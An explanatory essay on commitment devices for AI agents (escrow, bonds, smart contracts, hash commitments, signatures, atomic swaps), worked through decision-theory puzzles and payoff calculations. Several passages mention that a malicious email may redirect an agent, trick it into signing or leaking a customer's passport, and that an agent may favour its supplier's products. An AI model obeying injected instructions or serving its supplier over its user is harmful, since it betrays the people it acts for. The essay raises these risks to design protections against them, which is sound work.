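# Smart contracts, escrow and cryptographic commitments as commitment devices for AI agents

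## Why agents need to bind themselves, and what the devices are

A commitment device removes or penalizes one of an agent's later options so that others can rely on what the agent will do. Tenants leave deposits, companies sign contracts that a court will enforce, and generals have burned their boats to rule out a retreat. AI agents, programs that buy, negotiate and carry out tasks for a person or a company, have newer devices. An agent can place money in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until stated conditions are met. It can post a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks an agreement. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a value without showing it and lets others check the value once the agent reveals it. It can supply an attestation, which is evidence that a particular program produced a particular output. It can also deploy a smart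 contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and executes its terms without further consent from the parties.

The theory of commitment predates smart contracts. Game theorists of the 1950s mostly studied what groups of players could guarantee themselves by acting together, and assumed that agreements could be enforced. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the shift away from this approach to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose examples repeatedly depended on whether a party could bind itself.

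### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents each hold an item worth 1 to its holder and 2 to the other agent. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand its item over (cooperate) or keep it (defect). They will never deal with each other again. If both hand over their items, each ends up with 2. If both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands its item over, it ends up with 0 and the other has 3. In each cell below, the row agent's payoff comes first.

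| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each invited to testify against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version with two people who would each prefer the other's cap. Any trade between strangers has a somewhat similar structure.

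If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for the column agent. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. To reason this way, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs, not how clever or selfish the other agent is.

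Talking does not help, because neither agent lacks information. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to show that the right kind of commitment does help. If the row agent commits to cooperating whatever happens, the column agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. If the row agent instead commits to cooperating if and only if the column agent does, the column agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates out of self-interest.

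### Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers a lift into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that the driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and that dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent has already been rescued and gains nothing by paying. An agent that can foresee itself reasoning this way cannot honestly say in the desert that it will pay, so the driver almost certainly leaves it there.

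Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, involves a prediction but no bargain. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Because the contents are now fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains. Yet at 99% accuracy, agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000.

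### Two ways of reasoning

An agent using causal reasoning chooses the act with the best expected effects, as causal decision theory prescribes. With predictor-dependent reasoning, an agent chooses partly because others have predicted its choice or run the same decision procedure, even when its act cannot affect them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, causal and predictor-dependent reasoners both defect against an unrelated stranger. If the opponent is a twin that reaches its decisions by the same steps, a causal reasoner still defects, because its choice has no effect on the twin's. A predictor-dependent reasoner treats the two choices as moving together, so it compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin version has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where the causal reasoner takes both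 boxes and the predictor-dependent reasoner takes one. Twins are an ordinary case among AI agents, since two companies may well send copies of the same model to negotiate with each other.

Evidential and functional decision theory both favour one box and cooperation with the twin, but they disagree about the hitchhiker. Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be gladdest to learn one had chosen. Once the agent is in the city, it already knows that it has survived, so this theory, like causal reasoning, recommends keeping the $1,000. Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure. The driver models it in the desert when judging whether the agent will pay, so the theory recommends paying.

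Causal reasoners can avoid these losses by binding themselves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that a causal reasoner would gladly bind itself to taking one box, provided the binding took effect before the prediction. The binding would then cause the money to be there. The hitchhiker could likewise sign over the $1,000 while still in the desert, and the trader could offer the conditional deal described above, since these acts also work through ordinary cause and effect.

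A recurring question is whether an agent still needs predictor-dependent reasoning if it can bind itself by an ordinary act that others see before they move. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because binding takes foresight and can use up resources. How widely this objection applies depends on what the devices can do and what resources they require.

### What makes a commitment device work

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change an option's payoffs (for instance, by adding a penalty for breach), from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Both alter the situation the agent will face later.

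A bare promise to pay does not change the incentive to break it when payment is due. Schelling (1956) observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that parties need promises wherever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat, and that a promise needs some backing to be convincing. For example, nobody would lend money to a corporation that lacked the "right" to be sued, even though that right looks like a liability.

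Reputation would give the hitchhiker a reason to pay if other drivers would hear about a broken promise and the hitchhiker expected to need more lifts. Dafoe and colleagues count reputation as a commitment device because it is an asset that an agent can put up as collateral. But nobody else holds that collateral. An agent with little future business, or one that can return under another name, may find it worth losing its reputation to break a promise.

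A disposition is a trait of the agent itself, such as being the kind of hitchhiker who pays. It saves the hitchhiker's life only because the driver can detect it, which is why the story needs a near-perfect lie detector. With a commitment device, the driver can inspect the arrangement instead of judging the agent's character.

Schelling's example of a house sale shows what such an arrangement needs. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

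For this to work, the binding must be hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller could seek out the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. The binding must also be visible to the other side, because a bet the seller never hears of constrains the buyer without influencing the seller. It must be in place before the other side acts. If buyer and seller each post a letter with a binding final offer, and the letters cross, they have incompatible commitments and no sale. In Newcomb's problem, once the predictor has left, an agent gains nothing by signing a pact to take one box. Finally, the penalty must outweigh the gain from breaking the commitment. Had the forfeit been $3,000, the buyer would still have come out $500 ahead by paying $16,500, and the seller could have held out for nearly $17,000.

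Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments like these. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" were absolutely binding. Programmers have since built something fairly close to that for the narrow class of things a blockchain can hold.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. To add an entry, such as a payment, a user signs it with a secret key that only the account holder should have. The computers check new entries, group them into blocks, and use a fixed rule to agree on which block comes next. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next block, and the other computers can detect that the altered copy is wrong.

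In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) call blockchains tamper-evident and tamper-resistant, and reject the popular description of them as immutable. On a public network, someone who controls more than half of the resources used to make blocks can replace recent ones, at great expense. Users can also agree to rewrite the record. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took $50 million. A clear majority of users then moved to a new version of the chain that returned the money. An entry that is hard for one party to undo is therefore considerably easier to undo when nearly all users act together.

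The computer scientist Nick Szabo defined a smart contract in 1994 as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". On a blockchain, it consists of code and data stored at its own address. When a user sends it a transaction that calls one of its functions, the network's computers run the code and must all reach the same result before that result goes into the ledger. Ethereum's developer page *Introduction to smart contracts* lists the features that make smart contracts useful for commitment: the contract has its own balance, no user controls it, by default nobody can delete it, and its transactions are irreversible.

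Smart contracts are usually compared to a vending machine, which releases the snack when the right coins go in and has no shopkeeper to change the terms. The developers' page includes code for a cupcake machine that only the owner can refill. A dishonest programmer could just as easily add a function that lets the owner withdraw all the money. Buyers are protected because anyone can read the code before paying, but this does little for those who don't read it. The project's guide for beginners, also called *Introduction to smart contracts*, warns that users often approve transactions without understanding what they will do.

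A contract like this can settle the trade in the payoff table if both items are tokens on the same blockchain. The contract takes custody of each token and swaps them once it holds both. If only one token has arrived by a deadline, the contract returns it. Neither agent can receive the other's item while keeping its own, which removes the outcomes worth 3 and 0. Each agent then chooses between 2 and 1, so causal reasoning is enough to make the trade.

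Smart contracts have more difficulty enforcing an agreement about something outside the ledger. The beginners' guide explains the need for smart contracts with an example in which Alice bets Bob $10 that she will win a bicycle race, she wins, and Bob refuses to pay. A contract that held both stakes would prevent Bob from withholding the money, but it couldn't determine who won the race on its own. It would need an oracle, a source that reports outside facts to it, and Alice and Bob would have to trust that oracle.

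### Why AI agents in particular

An AI agent already acts by sending commands to other software, so signing a smart contract is much like its other actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which one agent writes and deploys a contract that will pay another under certain conditions, and the other agent verifies the code. The paper adds that two humans could do the same. Unlike a human, though, an AI agent can sometimes let the other side inspect its decision procedure. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cautions that the other side may be unable to examine all of the agent's code, and that someone may change it after the inspection.

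AI agents need commitment devices because instructions and contract law bind them only weakly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) starts from the point that an agent's instructions are text, and text cannot make it comply. The agent may make mistakes, a malicious email may redirect it, or it may favour the products of the company that supplies it. Contract law influences people through the prospect of paying damages. An AI agent is not generally a legal person, and even if it were, a legal obligation would not by itself give it a reason to care about a breach.

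The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable, and for a large deal between two known firms that may well be enough. That liability is much less useful for many small trades between strangers, where enforcement can easily cost more than the trade is worth.

One copy of an agent's good reputation is only weak evidence of how the next copy will behave. An operator can copy an agent, restart it without its memory or replace it with another model, and two running copies of one model may serve different users and behave differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, recommends both smart contracts and reputation systems, but recommends reputation systems only where agents have persistent identities, since an agent could otherwise return under a new one.

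Money in a smart contract stays there whatever happens to the agent that deposited it. If a device instead works by modifying the agent's weights so that it will take the promised action, the user can defeat it by shutting the agent down, as Chan and colleagues point out. But a smart contract controls only what happens on the blockchain. If an agent posts a bond, promises to deliver a report and then goes offline, the contract can hand over the bond but cannot produce the report.

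## Escrow and deposits

If the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker had access to a blockchain, it could bind itself in two ways. It could lock the fare before the ride by moving $1,000 into a smart contract that pays the driver once the car reaches the city and returns the money if it hasn't arrived by midnight. The agent would then have no decision left to make about paying. Alternatively, it could keep that decision but post a bond that would make defaulting expensive.

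Locking the fare in escrow ties up only the $1,000 that the agent will owe. But the driver cannot put the ride itself in escrow, whereas a bond can back almost any promise, as long as someone can tell whether the agent kept it. Some designs use both escrow and a bond. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the client locks the fee in escrow and the agent doing the work posts collateral.

### How large a bond has to be

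Suppose that defaulting saves an agent an amount t, and that an agent that defaults loses its bond S with probability q. This probability may be below 1 because defaults can go unnoticed or be hard to prove. An agent that keeps its promise gives up t and gets its bond back. An agent that defaults keeps t and loses qS on average. If the agent cares only about its average payoff, it keeps the promise when

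qS > t, or equivalently S > t/q.

For the hitchhiker, t is $1,000. If the driver can prove a default 80% of the time, the bond must exceed $1,000/0.8 = $1,250. With a $1,200 bond, an agent that defaults loses $960 on average, which is $40 less than it would pay the driver. With a $1,300 bond, it loses $1,040 on average, so paying is $40 cheaper.

A causal reasoner with $1,300 to post can work backwards from the end of the story:

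1. In the city, paying costs $1,000 and defaulting costs $1,040 on average, so the agent will pay.
2. The driver can read the contract and do the same sum. Expecting $1,000, the driver gives the ride, provided the trip costs less than that.
3. In the desert, the agent can foresee both of these steps. Without a bond, the driver leaves it to die. With a bond the agent gets the ride and pays $1,000, so it posts the bond.

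Game theorists call this method backward induction. Here it yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game. To predict what the agent will do, the driver only needs to know the size of the bond and that the agent prefers more money to less. The agent pays because defaulting would cost it more, so the driver doesn't have to judge whether the agent is sincere.

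The formula assumes that an honest agent never loses its bond. If an agent that pays still loses the bond with probability p, because someone judges the case wrongly, the condition becomes (q − p)S > t, which no bond can satisfy if p equals q. With p = 0.1, the hitchhiker's bond has to exceed about $1,429, and an honest hitchhiker loses about $143 on average to wrong judgments.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, treats q as the chance of detection multiplied by the share of the stake that the contract then takes. If the hitchhiker's contract took only half the stake, the minimum would double to $2,500. The prototype's stakes are only large enough to deter cheating for gains of about $0.10, and its authors warn that anyone handling large sums must reset them.

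### The life of an escrow contract

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for agents on Ethereum. A client pays for a job, a provider does it, and an evaluator decides whether the provider has earned the money. Agents already use a similar arrangement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a shared escrow contract that pays the provider, minus fees, when a job succeeds and refunds the client when it fails or expires.

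Suppose one agent hires another to translate a manual for $200. The client creates the job, names the evaluator and agrees on a price with the provider. The client can still cancel at this stage, so a provider that starts early may not be paid. The provider could also raise the price just before the client's payment goes through. The draft standard prevents this by making the client state the price it expects, so that the contract can reject any other. The sample code published with the draft leaves out this check, so a client that had authorized the contract to take more than $200 could overpay.

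The client then funds the job and can no longer withdraw the money on its own, which protects the provider while it works. If the provider does nothing, the client's $200 stays locked until Friday. The contract's administrator could do more damage, because the sample code lets it replace the program or raise the platform fee to the entire payment while a job is under way. An agent therefore has to inspect each contract it uses, including who can change it.

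The provider delivers by submitting a short reference to the finished work, such as a hash of the file. That reference might point to gibberish. Even an honest provider risks not being paid, since a client that already has the translation has little reason to want the payment to go through.

Only the evaluator can now approve or reject the work. The draft allows the client to be its own evaluator, so the client could keep the translation and still refund itself. A separate evaluator might side with either party, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious one can decide however it likes.

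A program can replace the evaluator where it can check the result. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof, which the contract verifies before paying. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel agency's agent that collects a family's €300 from escrow by proving that it has booked three hotel nights and obtained a visa. The family cannot withhold the money once the contract accepts the proof. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets its money back, however much work the agency has done. Other jobs depend on whoever reports delivery. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 called the evaluator the place "where the real complexity lives".

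When the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a full refund, even if the provider has already submitted the work. An evaluator can therefore give the client a free translation by doing nothing. Without a default outcome, one agent going offline could freeze the money forever, but any default can be abused. If the contract paid the provider by default, the provider could deliver gibberish and hope that nobody objected in time.

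Deadlines also cause trouble when the seller's system is not synchronized with the blockchain. Say an escrow hold on an airfare expires at 6:00. The airline issues the ticket at 5:59, but its claim for payment reaches the blockchain at 6:01. By then the buyer may have both the ticket and the money. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) set an earlier deadline for issuing the ticket, which leaves time for the claim to go through. The contract does not pay for a ticket timestamped after that deadline. The three work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and they have not yet measured its performance in use.

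*ERC-8183* has no dispute procedure, so a rejection or an expiry is final. An appeal would help a provider with a bad evaluator, but it would also let a satisfied client dispute the work in the hope of a refund. Deposits can make such disputes unprofitable.

### Deposits from both sides

Suppose an item priced at $100 is worth $150 to the buyer and $50 to the seller. If the seller ships first, the buyer does better by keeping the item and not paying. The seller can foresee this and doesn't ship, so each misses out on a $50 gain. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two published contracts that use deposits to make such a trade work, one for digital files and one for physical goods. Only the contract for physical goods still works when the parties can also bind themselves to threats against each other.

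*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract for selling files. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file, and assumes the buyer knows the right file's hash in advance. The seller publishes a contract with the price and the hash, and adds a deposit. The buyer pays in the price and its own deposit. The seller then sends the file, encrypted and digitally signed. The buyer either accepts the file or complains by submitting what it received. If the buyer complains, the contract recomputes the hash. If the file is wrong, the seller loses its deposit and the buyer gets all its money back. If the file is right, the buyer loses its deposit and the seller gets the price.

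The table applies these rules to a file that sells for $100, is worth $150 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to copy. Each deposit is $20. "Garbage" means a string that the contract cannot decrypt with the seller's key.

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | $100 | $50 |
| Right file | Complains | $100 | $30 |
| Right file | Stays silent | −$20 | $30 |
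| Wrong file | Complains | −$20 | $0 |
| Wrong file | Accepts | $100 | −$100 |
| Garbage | Complains | −$20 | −$120 |
| Garbage | Accepts | $100 | −$100 |

The buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about the wrong one. The seller therefore expects to gain $100 by sending the right file and to lose $20 by sending the wrong one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits. In that equilibrium, the seller gains the price and the buyer gains the file's value minus the price.

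The garbage rows cast doubt on this. The seller may send the file outside the blockchain, so the contract has no record of which party produced a garbage string. If the buyer complains, the contract destroys both deposits and the price. A buyer that receives garbage therefore loses $120 by complaining and only $100 by accepting. If it cares only about money, it accepts, and the seller earns as much from garbage as from the real file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's analysis misses this case because it doesn't include accepting a bad delivery among the buyer's moves. Landis and Schwartzbach use a simplified version in which the seller submits the file, or an encrypted copy, to the contract itself. That should solve this problem, because the contract would then have a record of what the seller sent.

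A spiteful buyer can also cost the seller $120 by giving up $20 of its own. It only has to stay silent after receiving the right file, because the contract has no timeout at this stage and the money stays locked for good. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say their analysis does not cover people who will pay to harm the other side. Larger deposits make spite more expensive, but they also make the trade harder to afford.

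A contract can't check the delivery of physical goods against a hash. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) includes an escrow contract for such goods that needs no judge. For a $100 item, the buyer and seller each deposit $200. When the buyer confirms delivery, it gets $100 back and the seller gets $300. The buyer therefore loses $100 if it refuses to confirm, but it can still refuse and cost the seller $300. The authors used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the contract pays out correctly when both parties follow the protocol, but the proof does not address whether they would want to follow it.

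Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, adds an arbiter who is used only in disputes. This is the contract for physical goods in Landis and Schwartzbach's comparison. The buyer puts the price in escrow and the seller ships the item. If the buyer is satisfied or doesn't respond, the seller is paid. To dispute delivery, the buyer must wager an additional sum that the arbiter will side with it. The seller can either concede, which returns the price and the wager to the buyer, or match the wager. If the seller matches it, the arbiter picks a winner, which receives the price and gets its own wager back. The loser's wager pays the arbiter.

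The wager has to be large enough that a cheating seller gives up, and small enough that an honest seller fights back. If x is the price, w the wager and e the probability that the arbiter gets a case wrong, this requires

x·e/(1 − e) < w < x·(1 − e)/e.

A wager can satisfy both conditions only if the arbiter is right more than half the time. For a $100 item and a 10% error rate, any wager between about $11 and $900 works. With a $100 wager, an honest seller gains an average of $80 by contesting a false complaint instead of giving up (a 90% chance of $100, minus a 10% chance of losing $100), while a cheating seller loses an average of $80 by contesting a true one. A buyer that falsely disputes a delivery already has the item, so only the money matters. It pays $100 if it accepts the delivery and an average of $180 if it disputes the delivery and the seller contests.

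Schwartzbach proves that honesty is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium. The seller ships, the buyer accepts, and each gains $50. The $80 margin in a dispute is x(1 − 2e). Like the q − p in the bond condition, it arises because the arbiter punishes a cheat with probability 1 − e and an honest party with probability e. If a coin toss replaces the arbiter, the margin falls to zero. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but cheats no longer lose anything by contesting.

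*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) calculates the deposits needed to make every dishonest move in this trade cost at least the full $100. If the judge errs 10% of the time, the buyer has to deposit $225 and the seller about $56. At a 40% error rate, the deposits rise to $600 and $150, so a poor judge can make a $100 sale impractical well before the error rate reaches one half.

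### Where a bond is not enough

An agent can post a bond only with money it can access when it makes the promise. In the original story, the hitchhiker plans to withdraw the $1,000 after it arrives. If it cannot access its account from the desert, it can neither lock the fare nor post a bond. A causal reasoner is then left to die, while an agent that the driver can see will pay still gets a ride. With access to $1,100, the hitchhiker could lock the fare but could not post a large enough bond.

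An agent with little money may be able to pledge something else. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using prepaid computing time as a bond, or withholding an agent's reward until someone has verified its work. But a withheld reward of $200 does little to deter a theft of $5,000. In an example from *AgentCity*, an agent must stake $376,259 for one high-risk task. An honest agent gets the stake back, but only agents with cheap access to capital can sensibly take part. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that a larger stake can even make cheating more attractive if locking up the money costs enough.

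Some harms are much larger than any bond. Suppose a travel agent could sell a scan of a customer's passport for $50, and the resulting fraud would cost the customer $20,000. If q is 0.8, a bond of $63 makes the sale unprofitable, because the condition depends on the agent's gain, not the customer's loss. But the agent might also leak the scan by mistake, or because a malicious email led it to do so. The bond would not deter either kind of leak, and $63 would cover very little of the customer's loss.

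In such cases it is safer to remove the option. The system that Ciliberto and colleagues propose holds the passport itself, hides the contents from the agent and sends the document only to the designated consulate, even if the agent asks to send it elsewhere. This protects the customer only against leaks through channels that the system controls.

A bond that someone else pays may have no effect on the agent. Suppose a company posts $1,300 on behalf of an agent built to maximize the balance of its own account. The agent saves $1,000 by defaulting and loses nothing. The company loses the bond, so it has a reason to supervise the agent or replace it. In effect, the company has made the commitment. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, which would give the other side someone to pursue for losses beyond the bond. The link could stay private, with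 a trusted intermediary holding the identity in case of legal action.

Outsiders can also weaken a bond that the agent posts with its own money. If an insurer refunds half of any forfeited bond, a hitchhiker who defaults loses on average only $520 of the $1,300 bond, and the minimum bond rises to $2,500. If a rival of the driver offers the hitchhiker $500 to default, the gain from defaulting becomes $1,500 and the minimum bond becomes $1,875. The driver may be unable to find out about either arrangement when deciding whether the bond is large enough.

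## What cryptography alone can fix

Most of the contracts described so far need someone to judge whether an agent kept its promise. Cryptography can replace that judge when the only question is what an agent chose and when.

### Hiding and binding

Suppose two agents are bidding for a used server, and the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. If they send their bids to a smart contract in plain text, the agent that bids second can see a bid of $70 and offer $71. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse version of this problem on real blockchains, where the operators who order transactions can read them first and insert one of their own just ahead of someone else's.

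A cryptographic commitment lets each agent fix its bid without revealing it, by publishing a string computed from the bid. The scheme is hiding if nobody can work out the bid from the string, and binding if the agent cannot later open the string to a different bid.

A common construction uses a hash function H. To commit to a message m, the agent picks a long random string r, keeps both secret and publishes

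c = H(m, r).

Without r, a rival could hash every whole-dollar bid from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matches. If r is 256 bits long, there are 2^256 possible strings for each bid, far too many to try. To switch to another bid m′, the agent would need a string r′ such that H(m′, r′) = H(m, r). Cryptographers call two inputs with the same hash a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one for a good 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 attempts.

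The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each agent chooses a bid and a random string, and sends the contract their hash before a deadline.
2. Once that deadline has passed, the contract accepts no more hashes.
3. Each agent reveals its bid and random string before a later deadline.
4. The contract recomputes the hashes, rejects any bid that doesn't match, and sells the server to the highest remaining bidder.

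An agent could still cheat by copying its rival's hash in step 1 and the rival's bid and random string in step 3, which would let it match a bid it hadn't seen when it committed. Including the bidder's account address in the hashed input prevents this, because the copied hash fails the check when it comes from another account.

### A fixed value is not a fixed act

A cryptographic commitment binds an agent to a value it has chosen, but not to any later act. An agent that publishes a hash of "I will deliver the report on Friday" can later prove that it wrote the sentence, but it has no more reason to deliver the report than before.

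The same limit applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each agent publishes a hash of "cooperate" or "defect", and both then reveal their moves. If the agents still have to hand over the items themselves, an agent that revealed "cooperate" can keep its item.

Even a contract that holds both items and carries out the revealed moves doesn't make the agents cooperate. Each agent still gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other has sealed, so both seal "defect" and get 1 each. The hashes only ensure that neither agent sees the other's move before choosing, which was already a condition of the game.

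Hiding works against cooperation here. An offer to cooperate if and only if the other agent does can change the other agent's choice, but only if that agent can read the offer before choosing.

Committing to a move by hash doesn't change how either kind of reasoner plays against a twin. A causal reasoner still commits to "defect", and a predictor-dependent reasoner still commits to "cooperate". In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could publish a hash of its prediction before the agent chooses. The agent could check afterwards that the prediction came first, but the arguments for taking one box or two would be the same.

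Sealed moves are useful when moving second is an advantage. Two agents playing rock, paper, scissors over a network need them, because otherwise the second to move would see the other's move and win every round.

### Refusing to reveal

An agent cannot change a sealed bid, but it can refuse to open one. Suppose a bidder enters the auction under two names and seals bids of $75 and $90. It waits until its rival has opened a bid of $70, then opens only the $75 bid and saves $15. If the rival had bid $80, the bidder would have opened the $90 bid. Sealing several bids therefore restores much of the advantage of bidding second.

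A bond can fix this. The contract takes a $20 deposit with each hash and keeps it if the bidder hasn't opened the bid by the deadline. Withholding the $90 bid now saves $15 but forfeits the $20 deposit, so the bidder opens the bid, pays $90, and gains nothing from having submitted the extra one.

The contract can check whether a bid has been opened, so the chance of catching a silent bidder is close to 1. The deposit then only has to exceed what the bidder could save by staying silent. The seller doesn't know that amount in advance, but a deposit slightly above the highest permitted bid is always enough. Every bidder should deposit the same sum, because a deposit scaled to the bid would reveal the bid.

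An honest bidder can still lose its deposit if it goes offline, or if the operators who order transactions leave out its reveal until the deadline passes. A longer deadline reduces both risks but slows the auction.

Sun and colleagues distinguish commitment devices secured by cryptographic proof from those that rely on catching and penalizing defectors. The auction uses both, since the hash prevents a bidder from changing its bid, while the deposit only penalizes a bidder that doesn't open it. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties are insufficient where payoffs are occasionally enormous, and cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind. In the auction, a $20 deposit would not make a bidder open its bid if staying silent saved it $5,000.

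### Signatures

An agent makes a digital signature by combining a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. If a buyer and seller both sign a text stating the price and delivery date, neither can plausibly deny having agreed to it.

A signature is only evidence of agreement. Enforcement is up to a court, a platform or a smart contract that pays out when it receives the right signatures. One party also has to sign first. If the seller signs an offer at $80, the buyer can hold on to it while looking for a cheaper one, so a signed offer needs an expiry date.

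Signatures can make some bonds much easier to enforce. Suppose an airline's agent posts a bond and promises to sell each seat only once. If it signs sales of seat 12A to two different buyers, either buyer can send both signed messages to the contract, which can take the bond without a judge's ruling. This works only when the breach consists of signing something. If an agent fails to deliver a report, for example, no pair of signed messages can prove it.

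A valid signature also shows only which key was used. If a thief signs with a stolen key, or a malicious email tricks the agent into signing, the contract will accept the signature like any other.

### Swapping assets across two blockchains

A single contract can swap two tokens on the same blockchain, but it cannot hold tokens on two different ones. A hash and two deadlines can link the transfers instead. Suppose the row agent's token is on blockchain A and the column agent's is on blockchain B:

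1. The row agent picks a random secret s and computes h = H(s). It locks its token in a contract on A that gives the token to the column agent if that agent supplies s within 48 hours, and returns it otherwise.
2. The column agent checks this contract and locks its own token on B under the same h. The contract on B gives the token to the row agent if that agent supplies s before the same 48 hours are half over.
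3. The row agent claims the column agent's token by sending s to the contract on B, which makes s public.
4. The column agent copies s and uses it to claim the row agent's token on A.

If the row agent never reveals s, both agents get their own tokens back. Programmers call this an atomic swap, because either both transfers happen or neither does. The deadlines have to differ, because otherwise the row agent could claim the column agent's token in the last minute and leave the column agent no time to respond.

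With the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, causal reasoning is enough to complete the trade. Once both tokens are locked, the row agent gets 2 by revealing s and 1 by staying silent, so it reveals s. The column agent can foresee this and locks its token, so the row agent can safely start the swap. However, the column agent has to stay online, because it can end up with neither token if it misses the 24 hours after the row agent's deadline.

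Those payoffs are fixed, whereas market prices move. Suppose both tokens are worth $100 when the column agent locks its own. By the time the row agent has to decide, the column agent's token is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90, while the row agent's is still worth $100. The row agent completes the swap if the price is $110, gaining $10, and otherwise lets the deadline pass and loses nothing. In effect, it has a free option to buy the column agent's token for $100, which earns it $5 on average at the column agent's expense.

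The row agent could pay for the option by giving the column agent $5 at the start. It could also post a deposit on B that goes to the column agent if s hasn't appeared by the deadline. If the deposit were more than $10, the row agent would complete the swap even after the price fell. Shorter deadlines leave less time for prices to move, but also less time for an honest agent to claim.

### What these devices assume

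If an agent could find a collision between a $75 bid and a $90 bid before the auction, it could open whichever suited it. If the column agent could work out s from h, it could take the row agent's token without locking its own. If someone could forge an agent's signature, they could make agreements in its name and empty its account. Someone who stole the agent's key could do the same, even if the signature scheme were secure.

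People trust these schemes largely because attempts to break them have failed, and AI is now making some of those attempts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system.

The longer a commitment has to last, the more new research its cryptography has to withstand, so a ten-year escrow is at greater risk than a bid opened the day after it is sealed. Old hash commitments hold up fairly well. A new way of finding collisions would not by itself let an agent change what it had committed to, because the agent would need a different input that matched the hash it had already published, which is harder to find. Signatures are more exposed, because a contract that will release money in 2036 to whoever signs with a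 certain key will also pay anyone who can forge that signature in 2036.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several standards designed to resist quantum computers. These "post-quantum" standards include the signature scheme ML-DSA, which could protect long-lived contracts. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, the attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

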